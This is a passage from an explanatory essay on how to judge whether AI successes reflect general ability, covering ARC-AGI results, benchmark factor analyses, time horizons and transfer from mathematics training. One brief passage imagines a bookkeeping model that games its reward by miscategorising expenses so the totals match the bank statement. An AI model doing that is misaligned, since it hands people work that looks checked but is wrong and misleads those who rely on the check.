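averaged over a wide range of tasks. Suppose that three programs play an unfamiliar board game equally well. One needed 50 practice games. Another needed 5 million, so it was 100,000 times less efficient. The third needed none, because its programmer had worked out a winning strategy and written it in, which tells us that the programmer is clever. The scores are identical, but only the first program gives us much reason to expect success at the next unfamiliar game.

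This definition is better suited than a skill score to predicting what a system will do on new tasks, but it leaves out a lot of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to it. Researchers also can't simply calculate the formula for a language model, because nobody knows how to add up the model's built-in knowledge and experience.

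### What happened on Chollet's own tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks so that memorised knowledge would help little. In the first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is.

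The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also measures efficiency, by counting the moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact. It defines beating the benchmark as being at least as efficient as people, averaged over all the private games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it.

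ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly the scores changed:

| Model | Date listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Some of the differences come from the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. When it was set to reason only briefly, it scored 17.5% and 98%. OpenAI had already found that settings similar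 to the second set-up tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and, in one game, let it solve all six levels instead of only the first. July's low scores were therefore partly due to the model losing its reasoning between moves.

Even so, 62.7% in the standard set-up was a large improvement on July. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By this measure, efficiency no longer separates people from machines, although ARC Prize had expected it to keep doing so even after machines could finish the games.

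By Chollet's definition, this is much better evidence of general ability than a chess victory, but there are three reasons to be careful. Counting moves measures only the experience gained inside the game. It leaves out everything the model learned in training, which is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. (People also bring years of experience to a puzzle, so a completely fair comparison may be impossible.)

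The result also depends on which resource we count. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, so the run cost at least about $140 a game, while a human participant cost less than $18 for a completed game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

And the benchmark may measure skill at a particular kind of puzzle, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns. The table gives some support for this. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are almost equal on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, although differences in set-up may account for part of that gap. A high score on grid puzzles evidently did not guarantee success at puzzle games, even though both tests are supposed to measure the ability to handle novelty.

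Purpose-built systems can do well on the tests too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24% for last year's winner, and that another team won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as methods designed specifically for the contest. They run efficiently, under tight computing limits, but they aren't built for other tasks, such as translating a letter. So even on a test designed to resist task-specific preparation, we have to look at how a system got its score.

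ARC Prize itself does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees, and expects the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. But Marcus was impressed that it built symbolic models of the games, and thinks the key question is how robust that ability is.

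### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

Many people who use AI have no reason to care about Chollet's definition. A translator who loses clients to a machine loses them however much training data it needed. Bauschard (2026) likewise argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a system can make the assumptions behind schools obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition of general intelligence.

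When a system already does a task well, its skill is just as useful if developers trained it specifically for that task, and a company with enough money can repeat this for one valuable task after another. The origin of the skill matters when we predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. If developers have to train each skill separately, progress will depend on how much data, checking and money each task requires, and AI may take longer to learn a job that changes every month. If the system learns efficiently, it will also become good at tasks that developers didn't plan for.

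### How to decide

The following facts help to judge what a new success implies about generality. None is conclusive, and a single result often has entries in more than one column.

| What to find out | Suggests a general system | Suggests only a general method | Suggests neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One model learned many kinds of task, and people use the same model for other work | A model learned this task by a recipe that has worked elsewhere after fresh training | Developers tuned the system for this task, with no sign that the recipe works elsewhere |
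| Built-in knowledge | Little that is specific to the task | The rules, or a way to practise | Hand-written strategies or scores |
| Tools | Common tools, or tools the model wrote itself | A checker or simulator of a kind that other fields also have | A special tool that does most of the work |
| Search | Few attempts, which the model judges itself | Many attempts, sorted by an automatic checker | A vast search that relies on rules peculiar to the task |

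It matters who made the tools a system uses. In one set-up, Astra could write and run its own code while it played ARC-AGI-3. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for fighting and another to predict the guards' patrols. People would deserve much of the credit if they had written those programs, but Astra wrote them itself during the game. This is evidence that it could do the same for other problems if it has somewhere to run code.

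The most direct way to test whether a system is general is to give the same model a quite different task without further training. To test whether the method is general, developers have to use it to train a model on a different task and report the results, including failures. If a developer discloses neither the training nor the tools and won't let anyone else use the system, outsiders should credit the system only with the task it did until there is evidence of broader ability.

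## Measure how far abilities go together across AI models

Giving the same model a quite different task is the best test of generality, but outsiders often can't do it, because the developer keeps the model to itself or the task takes months to judge. Evidence from other models is easier to get. Developers and independent testers have run hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, and the scores show whether models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at other things.

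### Models as test-takers

Researchers analyze benchmark scores with the statistics used for human mental tests, treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then reduce the correlations between columns to a few dimensions, usually by one of two methods.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. If models that are good at one thing are good at everything, this sum will be close to a plain average. Factor analysis, which the studies of people use, sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, such as trouble with an unusual answer format, and explains only the variance that benchmarks share. Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis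 doesn't separate out these peculiarities, so they are counted as part of the supposed abilities. The percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable, because principal component analysis gives a share of all the variance and factor analysis gives a share of the common variance.

Either method will produce more dimensions than are real. A common safeguard, called parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on tables of random numbers with the same shape as the original. It keeps only the dimensions that are larger than 95% of those found in the random tables.

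### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first such analysis in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The three-factor model fitted the scores badly by psychologists' usual standards, which is not surprising with so few language models.

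In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 were left. All 12 tests correlated positively across these models, at 0.73 on average, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that is typical of people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests into four groups that psychologists use for people, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not support that division. They found only one other factor, which combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

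A general factor means that models that score higher on one task tend to score higher on others, and it can exist at any level of ability. In a group of very weak models, the model that is least bad at arithmetic could also be the least bad at everything else.

More recent studies mostly agree on a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three dimensions are larger than expected by chance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses a looser rule for which factors to keep and finds eight, splitting broad abilities such as reasoning into several distinct skills. The number of abilities found therefore depends partly on how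 one counts, but nearly all benchmarks correlate positively regardless of the method.

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models from best to worst. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 (about 62% shared variance) for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 (about 46%) for benchmarks in different categories. On this evidence, a mathematics score predicts coding performance almost as well as it predicts performance on other mathematics tests. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

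### One number for every model

Correlations this high encouraged Epoch AI to combine its benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

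The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, GPT-4 should score σ(3 × −0.40), or 23%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

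On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one number per model accounts for 81% of the variance on average, which is a good result for such a simple theory. Ho and colleagues do not believe that one number can fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

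Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for a pattern in such exceptions. The largest component accounted for about half the variance. A much smaller one, only just larger than would be expected by chance, had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, for example to operate a computer. It had negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The paper calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

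Among 2025 models of similar general capability, those that were better at agentic work tended to be worse at advanced mathematics. Judging models by mathematics alone would therefore have underrated Claude as an agent. The pattern may not be permanent, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later.

### How steady progress creates correlations

Suppose AI companies release four models a year for three years, and skill at mathematics has nothing to do with skill at drafting contracts. In the first year, the models' scores on the two tests are 35 and 35, 35 and 45, 45 and 35, and 45 and 45, so the mathematics score doesn't help predict the contracts score. The four new models in each later year follow the same pattern, with every score 20 points higher than the year before. The correlation between the two scores is zero within each year but 0.91 across all twelve models.

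Something similar happens with real models, because later ones are better at nearly everything. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a company that trains its model for twenty benchmarks can raise all twenty scores even if the skills are unrelated.

The models are also not independent test-takers. Many learned from much the same text, and many in public lists are modified copies of the same original. Kearns adds that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. Near-copies make a sample look larger than it is, but they probably did not create the correlations that Ilić and Gignac found, because the results were very similar in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models.

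### What remains after adjusting for size or date

Researchers can remove part of this effect by adjusting for size. They fit a curve that predicts each score from a model's number of parameters, the adjustable connections in its network, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A model that scores 70 where models of its size usually score 60 gets +10. Correlations between these differences show whether models that beat the prediction on one task also beat it on others.

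Kearns adjusted for model size across 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, which included counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The mean rank correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in one score that another explained, which fell from about 41% to about 23%. Model size therefore accounted for nearly half of the variance the scores appeared to share.

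Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory proxy for size, but rescaling the scores was enough to break up that factor without any information about size. In a statistical model of the raw scores, one dominant factor had 72% of the common variance. Kearns's model that included size also used rescaled scores, and it had three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with rescaled scores but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The drop in the correlations is better evidence, but it leaves a good deal of correlation that size does not explain.

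Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so more recent studies adjust for release date instead. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. After the adjustment, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively.

The most recent analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot covers 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The dominant factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before the adjustment for date and 59.6% after it.

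| Analysis | Adjusted for | Mean correlation | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | 0.64 to 0.48 | – |
| Krakauer | Release date | 0.82 to 0.71 | 90% to 77% of total variance |
| Zhu | Release date | 0.79 before; none given after | 74.5% to 59.6% of common variance |

Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports the test as failed, but the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns that Zhu acknowledges, so missing it by a tenth of a point means little. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

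The part of the correlation that these adjustments remove is real, because newer models are better. Someone who knows only a model's mathematics score can reasonably use the unadjusted correlation. But we nearly always know that a record-breaking model is new and probably large, so we should already expect it to be good at most things. The adjusted correlation measures how much the record adds to that expectation.

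### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened because AI companies have begun to specialise. Krakauer bases this on the largest component, calculated separately for each period using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
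| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period's fall from 92% to 64% means little because the period has only four models, too few for a statistical test. For the previous period, which had seven models, Krakauer's calculations randomly shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between them. The largest component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce 64% more often.

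The fall from 92% to 80% is slightly better supported, and Krakauer finds a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, when a fifth benchmark is added. Specialisation may be the reason, or the tests may have become too easy. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, luck accounts for more of the remaining differences. With all the models pooled, the largest component of the four-benchmark set explained more than 90% of the variance throughout. In Zhu's much newer data, the largest component still explains 79% of the total variance, but the benchmarks are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

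Krakauer also reports that benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once the general factor is removed, and infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Much of this negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. The general factor is almost a plain average of the five scores, so whatever is left after subtracting it must add up to roughly zero for each model. Five quantities with equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

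### Do tests of practical work measure anything else?

Zhu mainly asks whether benchmarks of practical work measure an ability that academic benchmarks miss, which is close to the question a famous proof raises. Four of the twelve benchmarks test practical work. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench, models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, models must use tools to complete a customer's request while following a company's rules.

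These four did not form a separate group by the rule Zhu had chosen. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other, and parallel analysis kept only one factor, before and after adjusting for date.

Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration. They correspond roughly to practical work, academic knowledge, and physics and hard reasoning. GDPval loaded 0.84 on practical work and about zero on hard reasoning. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, showed almost the reverse, loading 0.99 on hard reasoning. But the two factors correlated at 0.67, which, together with the loadings, implies a correlation of about 0.6 between CritPt and GDPval after adjusting for date. Of the figures in these studies, this may be the best measure of whether elite reasoning goes with professional work, but it is rough because the loadings have wide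 intervals and no rule supported extracting three factors.

Zhu also tested how well scores on one benchmark can be predicted from scores on the other eleven, checking the predictions on models not used in the fitting. For the four work benchmarks, release date and size alone explained 46% of the variance. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. Using three factors instead of the average explained 81%.

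The improvement is small, but its interval excludes zero, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average misses. But the improvement depends on the statistical method. Methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, did worse with three factors than with the average. The three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to practical work.

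When Zhu hid GDPval, the eleven remaining benchmarks still included the three other work benchmarks, so the result does not show that academic tests alone predict 77% of the differences in practical work. Zhu recognises that hiding all four at once would have been a better test, but did not run it.

The two tests disagreed partly because they set different bars. To count as a second factor, a dimension needed a size (eigenvalue) of at least 1.57, and the largest candidate reached only 0.91. A much weaker pattern is enough to improve a prediction slightly. Zhu recommends that anyone who introduces a benchmark for a supposedly new ability should run both:

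1. **Structural test:** adjust all scores for release date, fit a factor model, and see whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. **Predictive test:** hide the new benchmark, and see whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict it better than their average does.

A benchmark that passes both tests adds a new ability to the set. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares some finer structure with the other benchmarks but has no factor of its own. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again. The predictive test works only if the set includes related benchmarks, so testing for an ability that no other benchmark measures requires outside evidence, such as performance in a real job.

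### One underlying ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

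In the deep world, a model that proves a great theorem should also be better at tasks nobody has trained it for. In the contingent world, the proof shows that the developer invested successfully in mathematics, and other tasks will improve only as fast as someone pays to improve them.

Adjusting for date does not settle the question, because at any given time some companies have more money, data and skilled staff than others. A company with more of these could improve each ability separately, and its models would then beat the average for their date on everything, as they would in the deep world.

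Claude models tend to be better at agentic work than at mathematics. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, since it matched what people took to be Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries. Much of this spending would seem unnecessary if improvement in one field readily improved the others. The spending is not conclusive evidence, because training on specialised data may also improve performance on other tasks.

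A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has prepared for. If the models with the highest general capability also did best on it, that would be evidence for the deep world. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. The choice of benchmark may also be biased, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly get the most attention. Experiments that train a model on one task and test it on another are more direct, because researchers change one ability and measure the effect on others.

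The answer matters much more for forecasts about work that is rare, new or difficult to collect data on than for forecasts about professions that developers have already targeted. People in those professions should expect better AI either way, because developers with enough money can keep improving many abilities at once.

### Predicting long software tasks from one benchmark

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an ability that seems closer to real work than what most benchmarks test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the horizon as an ability score expressed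 as the time people need for a task, which makes it easier to interpret than an abstract index.

Ho and colleagues tested how well other scores predict this horizon. They fitted a straight line relating a score to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

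| Predictor | R² for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Combined capability scale | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 0.97, from about 10 models |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) and LiveBench | Below 0 |

A combination of many benchmarks predicted the horizon better than a typical single benchmark did. This finding is better supported than the ranking of individual benchmarks, which is not very reliable with only about ten models. FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, seemed to predict performance on long software tasks almost perfectly, but Ho and colleagues warn that such a high figure is easy to get with so few models. SWE-bench Verified was worse than no prediction at all, which is odd because it consists of software tasks.

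Comparing models from different years also inflates these figures. METR's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models released so far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. The high values show that models improved at mathematics and long software tasks over the same years, but they are much weaker evidence about which of two models released in the same month will be the better programmer.

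### What the correlations leave out about a single model

A correlation measures how models compare with each other, not how good they are in absolute terms. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025 the best models' time horizon for operating a computer through its ordinary interface was about 50 times shorter than for other kinds of task. But it was doubling at a similar rate, about two years behind the more intellectual tasks. Two abilities that grow together will correlate strongly, even though a model may be excellent at one and nearly useless at the other. Misplaced mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they accounted for 75% of the failures on one of the tests.

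Individual models can also differ greatly from the general pattern. Zhu's best predictions of GDPval scores explained 88% of the variance, but one version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. When Epoch AI launched the overall index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so judging that model by mathematics alone would considerably overstate its general ability.

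Record-breaking models are especially likely to be exceptions to the correlation between abilities. We notice them because of their best result, and a model is more likely to hold a record if its developer concentrated on that task or if it was lucky. A model that proves a new theorem is also performing above the range that most mathematics benchmarks measure, where there are few or no other models to estimate a correlation from.

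The score tables also leave out most narrow systems. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks to give a model a general score, and it warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Most of these tests would not make sense for AlphaProof, which works only on mathematics. Nearly all the models behind the correlations are language models built for many uses. We can therefore apply the correlations to a new record-holder only if we already know it is that kind of model.

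## Compare the famous task with the tasks you care about

Correlations among benchmarks describe typical models and typical pairs of tests. To judge whether an AI system that proves theorems could also keep a firm's accounts, we have to compare those two tasks directly.

### Six features that favour AI

Current AI does best on tasks with these features:

1. A complete written statement, so that the system doesn't need background that nobody wrote down.
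2. Cheap checking, by a program or a quick look.
3. Unlimited retries, where a failed attempt costs only computing.
4. Abundant training material, such as worked examples or problems to practise on.
5. No physical action.
6. No dependence on other people, who may answer slowly, change their minds or need persuading.

Proving a stated conjecture has all six. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) say that mathematics is an appealing test of reasoning because its problems are well posed and its answers are easy to verify. The table compares a proof with two ordinary jobs. It uses rough judgments, which someone who does the job could improve.

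| Feature | Proving a stated conjecture | Keeping a small firm's accounts | Planning a wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete written statement | Yes | Mostly, but some receipts lack an explanation | No, the couple work out what they want as they go |
| Cheap checking | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | Partly: totals must match the bank statement, but an expense in the wrong category can go unnoticed | No |
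| Unlimited retries | Yes | Until the tax return goes in | For the plan, but not for the day |
| Abundant training material | Yes | Plenty about the rules, little about this firm | Plenty of advice, few full records |
| No physical action | Yes | Nearly | No |
| No dependence on other people | Yes | Partly, since colleagues have to supply receipts | No |

The first column leaves out the choice of a conjecture worth proving, which has no cheap check.

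When a task has no automatic checker, developers can sometimes build a substitute. Programmers write tests for code. For work that no program can mark, AI companies train reward models to predict how people would rate an answer. These substitutes are weaker than a proof checker. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a sound one can fail because of formatting. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward can be imperfect as long as pursuing it improves performance on the real task. But a bookkeeping model rewarded only for matching the bank statement might learn to match it by putting expenses in the wrong categories.

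Retries help much more when a checker can identify the correct answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Only 16% of the attempts were right, but the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

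### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed a four-step method for measuring how demanding a task is, which the six features don't do. They call it ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels") and describe it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

1. The researchers wrote rules for rating any question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of several groups of sciences.
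2. The language model GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample. GPT-4o agreed with their consensus about as well as they had agreed with each other.
3. The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher.
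4. For each model, they trained a predictor that estimates the chance of success on a question from the question's ratings.

One of the 15 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that typically demand level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. On OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with demands of 4 or 5, it answered 13.3% correctly. A set of graduate science questions demanded less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but the model scored slightly lower on the science questions (59.1% against 61.8%) because they also required knowledge of the natural sciences. A great proof is evidence of a very high level on the reasoning scales, but a model can still fail a task because of its demands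 on any of the other scales.

When the predictor compared a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for tasks that the predictor had never seen and 75% for new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also realistic, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

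These good results support comparing tasks by their demands. But even the new benchmarks consisted of written questions whose answers could be marked, so the method would probably do worse at predicting performance in a job. It also needs a model's results on thousands of questions, which outsiders can't get if the developer keeps the model private. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales don't cover navigation or robotics and that their collection has very few good questions at the highest level. The ADeLe Team adds that much more powerful models have appeared since it developed this version in early 2025.

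One finding suggests that gains in reasoning can be broad. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people think. How much a model knew depended mainly on its size. But the reasoning models differed from the others in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

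### What happens when a model trains only on mathematics

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. The training method was the best predictor of whether they had, so the researchers compared two methods directly.

The researchers started with two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had been pre-trained but not yet refined into an assistant. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with the right answer. They trained the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, rewarding each right answer. Both copies trained on the same mathematics problems and nothing else.

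The two copies looked almost equally good on mathematics, where the AIME 2024 score rose from 13% to 52% with imitation and to 56% with reinforcement. They differed more on other tasks. On a programming benchmark, the score fell from 30% to 22% with imitation but rose to 41% with reinforcement. On a test of following instructions, imitation reduced the score from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement barely changed it, at 70%.

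Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with problems from the same collection, and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their results were less clear-cut. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after training on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | +48.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
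| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −10.6 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | +13.7 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +7.5 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −26.8 | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | −10.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.2 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | −49.5 | −7.7 | −1.2 |

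Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, reinforcement learning improved Qwen on eight and Gemma on four. Imitation made Gemma worse on all 14. Gemma may be the better guide to commercial systems because it had already been trained as an assistant and so had fewer easy gains left. But it also improved very little at mathematics, so there was little improvement to transfer to other tasks.

Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with ability. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement raised the planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%, but the same model scored 54.3% without that training when Cheng and colleagues tested it. Most of the gain may therefore reflect the test settings, or practice at giving an answer in the required form. Similarly, both models scored exactly zero on two tests after imitation, which suggests that the marking software could no longer find a usable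 answer.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics with other training material. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems scored by an automatic checker, and another on ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
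|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved every other ability in the table, which is strong evidence of transfer. Memory training, by contrast, barely improves people's performance on other kinds of mental task. But training on chat improved mathematics almost as much, and improved responses to open-ended requests much more. The model was never given correct answers to compare with its own during chat training, and 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks. Both facts suggest that much of the improvement came from drawing out abilities the model already had. If so, training on mathematics is not a uniquely effective way to make a model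 generally capable.

A separate copy trained to imitate 5,000 written solutions got worse even at mathematics. Its score fell from 71.6% to 65.8% on MATH500 and from 43.4% to 10.1% on graduate science questions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in a model trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school arithmetic from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone did not improve it.

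There is less evidence about training on code, and it conflicts. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, practice at picking the best of several answers on code helped models little with mathematics, although practice on mathematics also helped with code. But when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 33% to 46%, and its planning score also improved.

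All of these experiments briefly trained models far smaller than the ones that prove famous theorems. They are good evidence that transfer varies with the starting model, the training method and the target task. They can't show how much Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis improved its other skills, especially since leading developers train one model on many kinds of task.

### Why reinforcement and imitation differ

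Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the strategies each method strengthens. Reinforcement strengthens any of the model's own strategies that lead to right answers, while imitation strengthens whatever strategies the teacher used.

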